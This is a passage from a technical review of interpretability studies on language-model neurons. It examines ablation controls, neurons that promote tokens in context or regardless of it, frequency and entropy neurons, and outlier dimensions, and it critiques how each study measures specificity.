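| Qwen3 8B | 84.8 | 78.6 | 84.7 | 82.4 |

On eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, the result for Llama was reversed. The Wasserstein ablation lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 11 for the perplexity-matched control. The contrast was weaker in Qwen, where the Wasserstein ablation lowered accuracy more than the matched control on four of the eight tests.

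The random neurons show that the drop to 55% doesn't come from silencing the negative side of just any 1% of neurons. They are a weak control, though, because Kong and colleagues matched them to the selected neurons only in number and layer. The selected neurons might have larger outputs or be more important for everything the model does. The perplexity-matched control addresses this by making the overall damage equal, and it left grammar almost intact in Llama and Mistral. Its limitation is that it compares a few unusual neurons with a very large number of ordinary ones.

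Kong and colleagues also tested whether the sign of the negative outputs mattered or only their size. They reversed the sign of the non-linear function's outputs for negative inputs, without changing their size. Doing this to the top 2% of neurons in each layer raised perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277. Setting the same values to zero raised it much less, so a wrong sign can disrupt later layers more than a missing value does.

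Kong and colleagues did not examine which output tokens these neurons promote, so they did not classify any of them as context-conditioned or unconditional. Their ablation method could help study gated neurons that promote one token with positive activations and another with negative ones, such as the CodeLlama neuron for parentheses, but a researcher would have to apply it to the final activation instead of the gate. The final activation is also negative when the gate is positive and the linear input is negative, and their ablation leaves those cases unchanged.

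### Choosing the random neurons

A test of specificity needs more careful controls than a test of importance. Suppose that removing a neuron lowers the token's log-odds by 1.5 at targets and 0.3 elsewhere. The neuron may be a context-conditioned promoter, but confident predictions may also depend on many components, so that almost any disturbance lowers the token's log-odds more at targets. Comparing the neuron with random neurons can distinguish these explanations if the random neurons come from the same layer, typically write vectors of about the same length to the residual stream, and undergo the same ablation at the same positions. If they also have a much larger effect at targets, the positions explain the difference better than the neuron does. With 99 such controls, an irrelevant neuron would have the largest difference in only about one in a hundred tests.

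*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) takes this further for a vision model. Its controls disturb the model at the same place and by the same amount as the real ablation, but are unrelated to what the removed part computed. Using them, the study found that how other parts of the model compensated depended on the content of the removed part, not just on the size of the disturbance.

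For a single neuron, shuffling its activations among positions is a similar control. The neuron keeps the same set of activations, so its outputs are as large as before, but they no longer depend on the context. Shuffling neuron B would change very little, because its activations are nearly interchangeable. Shuffling neuron A would move most of its contribution from the 20 targets to positions where the token doesn't belong.

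## What tasks with known answers show

In ordinary text, a researcher knows which token came next but not which other tokens were plausible. In a constructed task where every prompt calls for one of a few answer tokens, the researcher knows both. Each prompt is then a target position for the correct answer and a hard off-target position for the other answers, which are plausible there but wrong.

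Such a task also allows a simple test for context dependence. Suppose there are $K$ answer tokens, each correct on an equal share of the prompts, and a component adds $x_v$ to the logit of answer $v$. On prompts where $t$ is correct, its advantage for the correct answer is

$$m_t=x_t-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{v\neq t}x_v.$$

If the component adds the same amounts on every prompt, its advantages sum to zero over the $K$ answers. An unconditional component that favours the right answer on some prompts must therefore disfavour it on others. A positive average over a balanced set shows that the component's output changes with the prompt in a way that favours the right answer.

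Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used this comparison in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* to study how models count the letters in a word, where the possible answers were 1, 2 and 3.

The correct token should be compared with all of its rivals. Miller and colleagues compared each correct parenthesis token only with the token that has one parenthesis fewer. A component that always adds 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the tokens for one, two, three and four parentheses would show an advantage of 1 on all three of their sub-tasks without responding to context. If each token is compared with the average of the other three, the component's advantages are −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2, which sum to zero.

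### The parentheses task

Rai and colleagues studied seven models with between 124 million and about 7 billion parameters. Every model has single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so there are four sub-tasks. Each prompt is a comment such as "#print the string 454" followed by an unfinished line such as `print(str(str(454`, which needs three closing parentheses. The integer varies across prompts, and the number of nested `str` calls determines the answer. Each sub-task has 350 prompts for analysing components, 150 for tuning and 150 for testing.

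They first discarded neurons that were unlikely to matter, keeping those with at least one of the four tokens among their fifty highest or fifty lowest static scores. Then they gave the remaining neurons, and all attention heads, two labels on each prompt. Let $a$ be a neuron's activation and $s_v$ its static score for token $v$. The neuron is "correct" if it adds at least as much to the right token $t$ as to any of the three rivals:

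$$a\,s_t\ \ge\ \max_{v\in\text{rivals}} a\,s_v.$$

It "promotes" a token $t$, right or wrong, if it adds at least half as much to that token as to its favourite token in the whole vocabulary:

$$a\,s_t\ \ge\ 0.5\,\max_{v\in\mathcal V} a\,s_v.$$

The table shows each model's accuracy on the two harder sub-tasks. It also shows how many of each model's neurons were correct on at least 70% of the prompts in one or in two sub-tasks. Every model scored 99% or 100% on the two easier sub-tasks.

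| Model | Accuracy, three due | Accuracy, four due | Neurons correct on one sub-task | Neurons correct on two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 155 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 235 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 365 | 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 626 | 3 |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | 391 | 5 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | 852 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | 1,893 | 2 |

No neuron passed on three or four sub-tasks. These counts come from larger sets of neurons than Rai and colleagues state. They say CodeLlama has 131,072 neurons, which is its number of layers times the width of its residual stream. The model has 352,256, and their list includes neurons with numbers too high for the smaller total.

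### What the labels can detect

Dividing both sides of either inequality by $|a|$ leaves only the sign of $a$, so both labels depend on the neuron's static scores and the sign of its activation, but not on how strong the activation is.

This explains why no neuron passed on three sub-tasks. A neuron with a positive activation is correct only when the answer is the token with the highest of the neuron's four static scores, and one with a negative activation only when the answer is the token with the lowest. The other two tokens can never rank first, so the result follows from the algebra and would hold for any model. Rai and colleagues describe it as a constraint of the architecture. Attention heads do not have this limit. Head 0 in layer 30 of CodeLlama was correct on almost 100% of prompts in all four sub-tasks, compared with 96% for the whole model.

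Passing on one sub-task is weak evidence that a neuron promotes a token in context, because a neuron whose activation has the same sign on every prompt is correct on 100% of the prompts in one sub-task and on none in the other three. The 4,517 neurons that passed on exactly one sub-task could therefore include neurons that promote a token everywhere as well as neurons that promote it in context.

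The 17 neurons that passed on two sub-tasks are more informative, because each must have had mostly positive activations on one and mostly negative activations on the other. Eleven are in the two Llama models, which have gated layers. The other six are in models with GELU, where negative activations are always small, so on one of the two sub-tasks their contribution had the right direction but may have been too small to matter.

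The CodeLlama neuron described earlier, neuron 11 in layer 19, is among the eleven. Since it passed on the sub-tasks for one and four parentheses, its static score must be lowest for the single parenthesis and highest for the quadruple one. When the correct token has two or three parentheses, the neuron most strongly promotes a wrong one, whatever its activation. It also passed in Llama2-7b, the model from which Meta trained CodeLlama, so the behaviour may have existed before the extra training on code.

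### Low precision among close rivals

Rai and colleagues measured precision and recall using the promotion label and a balanced sample. The token under study was the correct answer for half of the prompts, and the rest came equally from the other three sub-tasks. Most heads and neurons had low precision and recall. A few had high recall, but none had high precision. They concluded that models rely on many components that also promote wrong tokens, and that the correct token ranks first because it gets the largest total boost.

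The design of the sample gives precision a narrow range for any neuron that always promotes the token when it is due:

| Where the neuron promotes the token | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Only when it is due | 100% | 100% |
| Also in one other sub-task | 100% | 75% |
| Also in two others | 100% | 60% |
| In all four | 100% | 50% |

Two features of the measurement could make neurons look less selective than they are. First, the promotion label ignores strength. The invented neuron A from earlier sections contributes 2.0 logits at target positions and 0.1 elsewhere. Because both numbers are positive, it would count as promoting its token everywhere, and its precision in the balanced sample would be 50%, the same as neuron B's.

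Second, the reported precision and recall are averages over the four sub-tasks. A neuron that promotes the single parenthesis exactly when it is due, and never promotes the other three tokens, has a recall of 100% for one token and 0% for the rest, an average of 25%. Its precision is undefined for the three tokens it never promotes, and if these values count as zero, its average precision is also 25%. It would be among the many neurons with low precision and low recall.

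Even a perfect measurement on this task would not show how a neuron behaves in ordinary text, because every off-target prompt also calls for a closing parenthesis. Suppose a million tokens of code contain 10,000 closing-parenthesis tokens, 200 of them triple. A neuron that promotes the triple parenthesis at all 10,000 positions and nowhere else would have these scores:

| | Parentheses task | Ordinary code |
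|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 100% | 1% |
| Precision | 50% | 2% |
| Lift | 1 | 100 |

The neuron seems to promote its token regardless of context on the task, while in code its effect depends strongly on context but not on how many parentheses are due. The findings of Rai and colleagues are evidence of this insensitivity to number, but they don't show what the neurons do in the middle of an English sentence.

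The task can also overstate how well a neuron tracks open parentheses. With one template per sub-task, the answer always varies with the length of the prompt, so a neuron that responds to length could seem to track open parentheses. The prompts of Miller and colleagues are harder to solve this way because they contain between 2 and 12 opening parentheses, some of them already closed, and the model has to work out the difference between the number opened and the number closed. CodeLlama's accuracy was 76% when three closing parentheses were due, and all the failures were on prompts with nine to eleven opening parentheses.

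### Amplifying heads and neurons

Rai and colleagues used their measurements to build a steering method, RASteer, which ranks components by the number of sub-tasks they pass, then by F1, and amplifies the highest-ranked ones. Amplifying sixty attention heads brought every model to about 100% on all four sub-tasks, except GPT-2 Small on the sub-task requiring four parentheses. Amplifying neurons helped little or not at all.

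This contrast is weak evidence that neurons are less specific than heads. Sixty heads are 5% of the heads in GPT-2 XL, while sixty neurons are about 0.02% of its neurons. Doubling a neuron's output just adds its existing contribution again, which may be far too small to change the answer. A fairer test would compare groups of heads and neurons with the same total contribution.

Good F1 scores for individual components don't guarantee that amplifying those components will help. Rai and colleagues found that the top sixty heads of GPT-2 Small and those of GPT-2 Medium had similar distributions of F1 scores, yet steering worked in one model and failed in the other. They attribute the difference to a factor they haven't explored.

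The steered models also give some indirect evidence about off-target promotion. If the boosted heads raised closing parentheses indiscriminately, ordinary code generation should suffer. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, boosting twenty heads changed the scores as follows:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 30.48% | 29.87% |
| Llama2-7b | 11.58% | 17.07% |
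| Pythia-6.9b | 10.36% | 10.97% |

CodeLlama solved one fewer problem, Pythia one more and Llama2 nine more. Boosting up to sixty heads lowered CodeLlama's and Pythia's scores by 1 to 1.5 points. This test was not repeated with neurons, so it doesn't show whether the neurons promote parentheses elsewhere.

### Neurons that select a Sudoku cell

A model trained on Sudoku provides a cleaner case. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps a Sudoku solver took on 2.7 million puzzles. The model's vocabulary has 729 placement tokens, one for each digit in each of the 81 cells, and a few special tokens. The model filled 98.4% of cells correctly on new puzzles.

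They looked for neurons that respond to forced cells, where the digits already on the board leave only one possibility. For every pair of a cell and a neuron in the last feed-forward layer, they calculated the neuron's average activation for each number of digits still possible in the cell. They then took the average for one possible digit and subtracted the highest of the other averages. Most differences were close to zero, but 91 neurons had a difference above 3.0. These neurons cover the whole board, with one for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other ten.

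These neurons select the cell after earlier layers have determined the digit. Their output weights add an average of 3.00 to the logits of all nine digits in their own cell, almost equally across digits, and about −0.02 to the logits of tokens for other cells. In 98.77% of more than a million forced placements, the right digit was ahead of the other eight before the last feed-forward layer acted. Raising all nine logits by the same amount preserves this lead and moves the whole cell ahead of the rest of the board.

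Whether such a neuron counts as specific depends on which tokens are compared. It contributes a lot to the logit difference between the right digit and a placement in another cell, but almost nothing to the difference between two digits in the same cell. If the nine digits are equally common, "3 in this cell" comes next at no more than about 11% of the positions where the neuron strongly promotes it. Judged on that token alone, the neuron would look like a poor promoter, even though its activity very closely tracks whether its cell is forced. Rai and colleagues would call this noisy promotion, but the noise is harmless here because another part of the model has already ranked the digits.

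#### A control on the same board

To test whether the model uses these neurons, Kniazev and Fijalkow collected 1,000 held-out boards with two forced cells. The solver fills forced cells in random order, so either placement is a valid next token. They mean-ablated the neuron or neurons for the cell the model was about to fill and measured both placements in the same run.

| | Change after ablation |
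|---|---|
| Logit of the correct digit in the ablated neuron's cell | −11.4 |
| Probability of that placement | −0.59 |
| Logit of the correct digit in the other forced cell | +0.66 |

The second cell is a strong control because it shares the text, the position, the ablation and the rest of the run with the first, and both placements are correct. If the ablation merely disrupted the model, both logits should have fallen.

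These neurons are in the last layer, so the small rise for the second cell must come from the loss of their slight negative effect on other cells and from the final normalisation, which usually scales up what remains when a large output is removed.

The size of the drop also fits the output weights. The 3.00 comes from the weights alone, so it is probably the boost per unit of activation. An activation of about 4 would then account for most of the 11.4.

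The second cell alone shows only that the neuron promotes one cell's tokens and not another's. A neuron that always promoted the first cell would also pass this test under zero ablation. Mean ablation rules that out if the average comes from a wide range of boards. In the sample of forced placements, a given cell was forced on about 2.7% of boards, so the average activation should be close to the resting value. The large drop therefore supports context dependence, as do the activation measurements.

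Kniazev and Fijalkow used a similar control for three attention heads that respond to particular rows, columns or boxes. Removing a head raised the logits of illegal placements in its own region by 0.94 to 1.69 and slightly lowered them in another region of the same type.

#### How far the result generalises

The Sudoku model shows that training can produce feed-forward neurons with a precise trigger and a confined effect. It provides much less evidence about how common such neurons are in language models.

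One difference between the Sudoku model and a language model is the number of neurons per token. The last layer of the Sudoku model has 3,456 neurons for 729 placement tokens, which is almost five per token and more than forty per cell. The last layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there is far more reason for one neuron to serve several purposes in a language model.

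The training data are also unusually regular. The solver fills every forced cell before it tries any other rule, so when there is a forced cell, one of a few known tokens almost always comes next. Human writers don't follow such a rule, and most cues in prose only make a word more likely. Kniazev and Fijalkow note that they trained one architecture on one type of puzzle and did not test other sizes. The nearest equivalents in language are probably narrow patterns with a nearly certain continuation, such as fixed phrases and code syntax.

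### Context dependence with the wrong cue

A contribution can vary with context without tracking the correct answer. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five instruction-tuned models how many times a word appears in a short list. Given "apple" ten times, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 when the words were separated by spaces and 10 when they were separated by commas, line breaks or vertical bars.

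Venkatesh traced the wrong answer to the feed-forward part of layer 26 and measured how much that layer added to the wrong count's logit minus the correct count's. A positive number means the layer raised the wrong count's logit relative to the correct one's.

| Separator and wording | Contribution of layer 26 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces, original question | +1.75 | 14 |
| Spaces, "how many" wording | +1.06 | 10 |
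| Line breaks | −2.13 | 10 |
| Vertical bars | −3.13 | 10 |
| Commas | −4.13 | 10 |

The list has ten items in every row, so the correct token is always the same, but the layer's contribution changes sign with the separator. A researcher who tested only lists with commas would conclude that the layer helps the model count, although lists with spaces suggest the opposite. The sign of the contribution doesn't determine the model's answer. In the second row, the layer favoured the wrong count, but the rest of the model outweighed it, as Venkatesh acknowledges.

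Ablating the layer confirms that it affects the answer. With ten items and spaces, zero ablation moved the difference between the two logits by 2.25 towards the correct count, slightly more than the direct contribution of 1.75, but the answer remained 14. Mean ablation moved it by 3.75 and changed the answer to 11. The mean came from a list of ten different words, for which the intact model answers 11. Mean ablation may therefore have added a preference for 11 as well as removing the one for 14. That would also help explain why the ablated model was right on lists of eleven.

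In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the corresponding layer promotes 8 for space-separated word lists of several lengths. Venkatesh found that removing the layer changed the model's answer from 8 to 16 for a list of twelve words, and from 8, the correct answer, to 7 for a list of eight. A test on only the eight-word list would have made the layer look like a sound part of the counting process. The effect isn't universal, though, since the model counted correctly when the repeated item was the digit 0 or 1. The layer seems to respond to the kind of list but not its length, so its effect looks unconditional if the prompts vary only in length and context-dependent if they also vary in what they list.

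Datta and colleagues report a similar fixed preference when models count letters. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answers 1, and its last layer raises the probability of that answer by about 30 percentage points. That layer's attention part suppresses the correct answer by about 9 points, and its feed-forward part by about 8. The researchers measured this only on prompts that the model got wrong, all of which are off-target positions for "1". The usual problem is the reverse, where a component is tested only where its token is correct. Showing that the layer favours "1" unconditionally would also require the prompts where 1 is the right answer. Each prompt asks about a single word, so the result might not hold in longer text.

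Venkatesh interprets the layer in Llama as overwriting a count the model had already computed, because a linear regression can recover the correct count from the residual stream. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, explains counting errors differently. In Qwen3-8B and other models, the directions that encode a count are almost at right angles to the digits' unembedding vectors, so the count would hardly affect the digit logits even if no later layer interfered. This weakens the overwriting interpretation but does not cast doubt on the measured contributions of layer 26.

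Those contributions are for a whole layer and come from one prompt per condition. The layer's contribution differs by 5.88 logits between spaces and commas, which could happen in several ways. One neuron's contribution might change sign, a group that favours 14 might become inactive, or a different group that favours 10 might become active. Computing each neuron's contribution under each separator would distinguish these cases.

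## Neurons that act at almost every position

A constant preference for common tokens can be useful in ordinary text, particularly where the context gives little information, although a component that favours the same answer on every prompt looks like a fault on a task with known answers.

### Why a model falls back on frequency

The unigram distribution gives each token's share of all the tokens in a body of text, regardless of context. Suppose " the" makes up 5% of a text and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats at every position. If the model instead predicted the unigram distribution, its loss would fall to 3.0 nats wherever " the" comes next. The loss would rise to 11.5 nats wherever the next token is one that makes up only one in 100,000, but such a token rarely occurs.

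If $f$ is the unigram distribution and a model predicts the same distribution $q$ at every position, its average loss is

$$-\sum_t f_t\ln q_t=H(f)+\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(f)$ measures how spread out the unigram distribution $f$ is, and the model can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_t f_t\ln(f_t/q_t)$, measures how far the model's prediction $q$ is from $f$ and is zero only when they are equal. The best prediction a model can make without context is therefore $f$, which it can produce by setting each logit to $\ln f_t$.

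A trained model usually gets some information from the context, so it needs this fallback more at some positions than at others. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied Pythia 410M, whose training text is public. Across 10,000 tokens, the model's predictions tended to be closer to the unigram distribution when it was less certain. Part of this is unavoidable, since a prediction that gives nearly all its probability to one token must be far from the unigram distribution.

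### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues then looked for neurons that control how closely a prediction follows token frequency. They turned the unigram distribution into a direction in the space of logits by subtracting the vocabulary average from each token's log frequency:

$$v_t=\ln f_t-\frac{1}{|\mathcal V|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal V}\ln f_s .$$

Adding a positive multiple of $v$ to the logits raises common tokens and lowers rare ones.

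They mean-ablated neurons in the model's last layer one at a time and recorded the average absolute change in loss as the total effect. To see how much of it depended on frequency, they corrected the logits after each ablation. If $z$ stands for the original logits and $z'$ for the logits after ablation, the corrected logits are

$$z''=z'+\frac{(z-z')\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v .$$

The correction undoes only the part of the change that lies along $v$. The change in loss that remains is called the direct effect, where "direct" means that the effect doesn't pass through the frequency direction, not that it bypasses later layers.

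For example, if three tokens have frequencies in the ratio 4:2:1, $v$ is (0.69, 0, −0.69). If ablating the neuron changes their logits by −1.0, −0.2 and +0.4, the part along $v$ is (−0.7, 0, +0.7), which leaves −0.3, −0.2 and −0.3. This remainder is nearly equal for all three tokens, so it hardly affects their probabilities, and the neuron changes them almost entirely through frequency.

Stolfo and colleagues found several neurons with a large share of their effect along $v$ and named them token frequency neurons. They found similar neurons in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, where the frequency direction accounted for about 60% of the neurons' effect in the clearest cases. For GPT-2 Small, they had to estimate token frequencies from a public imitation of its training text.

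#### A neuron that points the other way

Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M brings predictions closer to the unigram distribution when its activation rises, even though its output weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model, on average, favours common tokens more than their frequency warrants, so suppressing them corrects the excess.

Suppose two tokens have frequencies of 80% and 20%, but the model gives them probabilities of 89% and 11%. Lowering the common token's logit by 0.69 changes the prediction to 80% and 20%, which matches the unigram distribution and is less confident.

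The general condition follows from differentiating the KL divergence. A small push against $v$ brings the prediction $q$ closer to $f$ exactly when

$$\sum_t q_t\ln f_t>\sum_t f_t\ln f_t ,$$

that is, when the model's prediction favours common tokens more than the unigram distribution does. The condition depends on $q$, so the same push can move one prediction towards the unigram distribution and another away from it. The published plot for neuron 417 covers only positions where the model's top prediction was correct. Easy, common words are probably over-represented there, so it's weaker evidence about the model's predictions in general.

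The neuron's effect on confidence also depends on context. When Stolfo and colleagues repeated a 100-token passage, neuron 417 became more active in the second copy. Limiting its activation to its average in the first copy made the model less certain, so the neuron increases confidence on repeated text. Both effects are possible because suppressing common tokens reduces confidence when the top prediction is a common token and can increase it when the top prediction is a rarer one.

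Token frequency neurons are therefore not constant promoters of common tokens. The search could not have found one, because mean ablation has no effect on a neuron whose activation never changes.

### Changing confidence without favouring a token

Entropy neurons, such as the one Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium, also change a model's confidence, but through the final normalisation. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. If a neuron doubles the normalisation's divisor, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the leading token's probability falls from 0.87 to 0.67.

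Stolfo and colleagues explained how a neuron with large output weights can adjust the model's confidence without changing the logits directly. GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no influence on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively along these directions. Their output makes the residual stream vector longer, so the normalisation shrinks everything else in it.

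To test this, they repeated the mean ablations while holding the normalisation scale fixed. This made no significant difference to the change in loss for 100 random neurons, but removed much of the effect for the six entropy neurons they selected. The scale accounted for around 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Llama2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B.

Entropy neurons can respond strongly to context even though they don't promote any particular token. Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small is much more active in the second copy of a repeated passage, where the model becomes very confident. Limiting its activation there reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. On natural text with repeated six-token phrases, the reduction was up to 20%. The neuron slightly increases the loss on correct predictions but prevents very large losses on confident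 mistakes.

### Neurons that affect rare tokens

A neuron that suppresses common tokens helps the model whenever a rare one comes next, so some token frequency neurons might also look like specialists in rare tokens. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, searched for such specialists by mean-ablating last-layer neurons. On 25,088 tokens of web text, they measured the average absolute change in loss on English words in the less frequent half of the vocabulary. In Pythia 410M, 1.7% of the neurons had a much larger influence than the rest, and the paper calls these rare-token neurons.

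A follow-up paper, *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), used a stricter cutoff for rare tokens, the 15th percentile of frequency, after discarding the very rarest. About 1% of last-layer neurons again stood out for rare tokens, in GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes. The same ablations showed no such group for common tokens. But the paper counted every token above the 15th percentile as common, which includes most of the vocabulary and many fairly rare words.

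An absolute change in loss has no sign, so a neuron that helps at half of the positions and does equal harm at the other half would score as high as one that always helps. An entropy neuron could also score high, because rare tokens are often unexpected and confidence affects the loss most when a prediction is wrong.

The first paper separates neurons that boost rare tokens from neurons that suppress them, but its measurements don't suggest two opposing groups. In Pythia 410M, the average cosine similarity between weight vectors is 0.107 among boosters, 0.133 among suppressors and 0.114 between the groups. The main text also reports an average similarity of about 0.41 between the activations of neurons in the same group, while the correlations in the appendix are about 0.05 or less. These are different measures, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on how closely the neurons coordinate.

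The two papers' results suggest that a few last-layer neurons matter a lot for rare tokens, but they don't show where each neuron acts or which tokens it favours. A neuron with constant activation would have scored zero.

### The last layer of GPT-2 Small

*Darkness Visible* gives the most detailed account of neurons that are active nearly everywhere. It examined the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and counted a neuron as firing when the absolute value of its activation exceeded 0.1. Seven neurons fired at between 79.2% and 91.4% of positions. Neuron 2123, the "exception" neuron, has an output direction with a cosine of 0.838 to the average of those seven neurons' output directions. Its activation exceeded 1.0 at only 11.3% of positions.

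An earlier study by the same researcher, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026), counted how many of the seven neurons had an activation above 0.1 at each of about 500,000 positions, and how often neuron 2123 also exceeded that threshold.

| Number of the seven that are active | Share of positions | Neuron 2123 active |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% |
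| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% |

By this measure, neuron 2123 is active mainly where the others are not, despite its similar output direction.

The pattern in the table is unlikely to be chance. Balogh drew 1,000 random sets, each with seven frequently active neurons and one rarely active neuron. The difference between the first and last rows of the table is 94.2 percentage points, and the largest difference in any random set was 53.5. A related claim, that neuron 2123 and the seven are "93–98% mutually exclusive", has weaker support. Two independent neurons that are active at 11.3% and 78.3% of positions would score 89% on this measure, and 220 of the random sets had a higher average than the real set.

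#### How firm the measurements are

The two papers report different rates of activity for neuron 2123. In the earlier one, its activation is above 0.1 at 11.3% of positions, while *Darkness Visible* reports an absolute value above 0.1 at 70.9%. The absolute value also counts GELU's small negative activations, but these can't fully explain the difference. *Darkness Visible* also describes a large cluster of activations near 0.3, a size GELU can reach only with positive values, whereas in the earlier paper the activation exceeds even 0.01 at just 13.1% of positions.

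The threshold also affects the main result. At the looser threshold in *Darkness Visible*, five of the seven neurons fired about as often when neuron 2123 was firing as they did overall. The evidence for opposite firing conditions therefore comes from the earlier paper's measurements.

The cosine of 0.838 also may not mean that neuron 2123 promotes the same tokens as the seven. Neuron 2123 is one of the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied, as are three others that *Darkness Visible* assigns to its exception group. If much of neuron 2123's output lies in directions that hardly affect the logits, the high cosine could come partly from those directions. Comparing the neurons' static scores across the vocabulary would settle whether they promote the same tokens.

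*Darkness Visible* interprets neuron 2123 and four similar neurons as resetting the prediction towards function words such as "the" and "and". These five supply 54% of the exception group's output by length, but zeroing all five raised perplexity by only 0.2%. The paper attributes the small effect to the rest of the residual stream overwriting their output. Another possible explanation, at least for the two that are entropy neurons, is that they write into directions the unembedding barely uses.

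#### Measurement and metaphor

Balogh measures activation counts and describes the seven neurons, metaphorically, as a committee that votes on whether the context is normal, with neuron 2123 handling the exceptions. Zeroing neuron 2123 changes perplexity by less than 0.1%, so Balogh calls that neuron a readout of the vote, not its cause. *Darkness Visible* ablates three groups of exception neurons but not the seven, so it doesn't test what the seven do.

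Descriptions of individual neurons are also interpretations. The first paper labels neuron 2460 "content words", while the second labels it "relational embedding". The first paper warns that nobody has independently checked its labels.

*Darkness Visible* also claims that the layer as a whole does harm when at least five of the seven neurons are active. At positions where all seven are active, the layer lowers the probability of the correct token by 0.020 on average. But the earlier paper found that removing the layer at such positions raises perplexity by 10.1%, so by that measure the layer helps. Both results are possible if the layer makes the model's predictions less confident. Suppose it changes the correct token's probability from 0.90 to 0.85 at one position and from 0.01 to 0.03 at another. The average probability falls from 0.455 to 0.440, but the average loss also falls, from 2.36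 to 1.83 nats.

These findings come from one small model and one kind of text. Balogh did not find the pattern in GPT-2 Medium or Large, but this was hardly a fair test because it used neurons with the same index numbers as those in the small model, and neurons in different models don't correspond just because they share an index.

### Outlier dimensions

The clearest evidence that models promote some tokens regardless of context comes from the residual stream, not from single neurons. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied individual entries of the last layer's output vector. They ranked the absolute values of all entries over 50,000 Wikipedia passages and called an entry an outlier dimension if its median value was in the top 1%. They set these dimensions to zero and had each model predict the next token of every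 passage.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, without them | Different tokens predicted, intact | Different tokens predicted, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama3-8b | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo2-13b | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
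| Qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13b | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-12b | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

When Macocco and colleagues removed the outlier dimensions from the first five models, accuracy fell and predictions became more varied, as one would expect if these dimensions promote a few common tokens. Removing the same number of random dimensions did not change accuracy by more than 0.1% in any model. When they set all but the outlier dimensions of Pythia-12b to zero, the model predicted " the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and was right 4.7% of the time.

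Macocco and colleagues also tested whether the outlier dimensions promote " the" only where it fits or everywhere. In passages where Pythia-12b predicted " States", the outlier dimensions still added about 5 to the logit of " the", roughly as much as in passages where it predicted a common token that these dimensions promote. The model still predicted " States" because the other dimensions raised its logit even more. The same held on average for other tokens that the model predicted equally often with and without the outlier dimensions. They conclude that outlier dimensions "act like a constant term".

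This is close to comparing target and off-target positions for " the", but the positions were chosen by the token the model predicted, not the token that came next. The off-target sample was also narrow, with at most ten alternative tokens per model. Outlier dimensions must, by definition, have a large value on at least half of the passages, which makes steady contributions more likely.

The result doesn't hold in every model. In OPT-13b and Gemma-9b, the outlier dimensions contributed almost nothing to the tokens they seemed to favour, and in StableLM-12b they favoured no clear set of tokens.

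Macocco and colleagues found that the number of times the full Pythia-12b predicts a token rises more steeply with frequency than the token's real count does. This resembles the excess that Stolfo and colleagues inferred from neuron 417, but it isn't independent proof, because Macocco and colleagues counted only the top prediction. Even a perfectly calibrated model would choose " the" every time it had a 40% chance and no other token had a higher one, though " the" would actually follow only 40% of the time.

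### Bias terms

A bias term is the limiting case of unconditional promotion, because its value doesn't depend on the text. Models such as GPT-2 and Pythia add a learned vector $\beta$ after the final normalisation, which adds $\beta\cdot u_t$ to the logit of token $t$ at every position.

Any neuron's output also contains a constant part. With $\bar a_i$ as its average activation,

$$a_i(x)\,w_i=\bar a_i\,w_i+\bigl(a_i(x)-\bar a_i\bigr)\,w_i .$$

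The first part, which mean ablation leaves in place, acts like a bias added to the residual stream. In a layer that already has an output bias, a neuron with perfectly constant activation would be redundant, since its output could be added to that bias.

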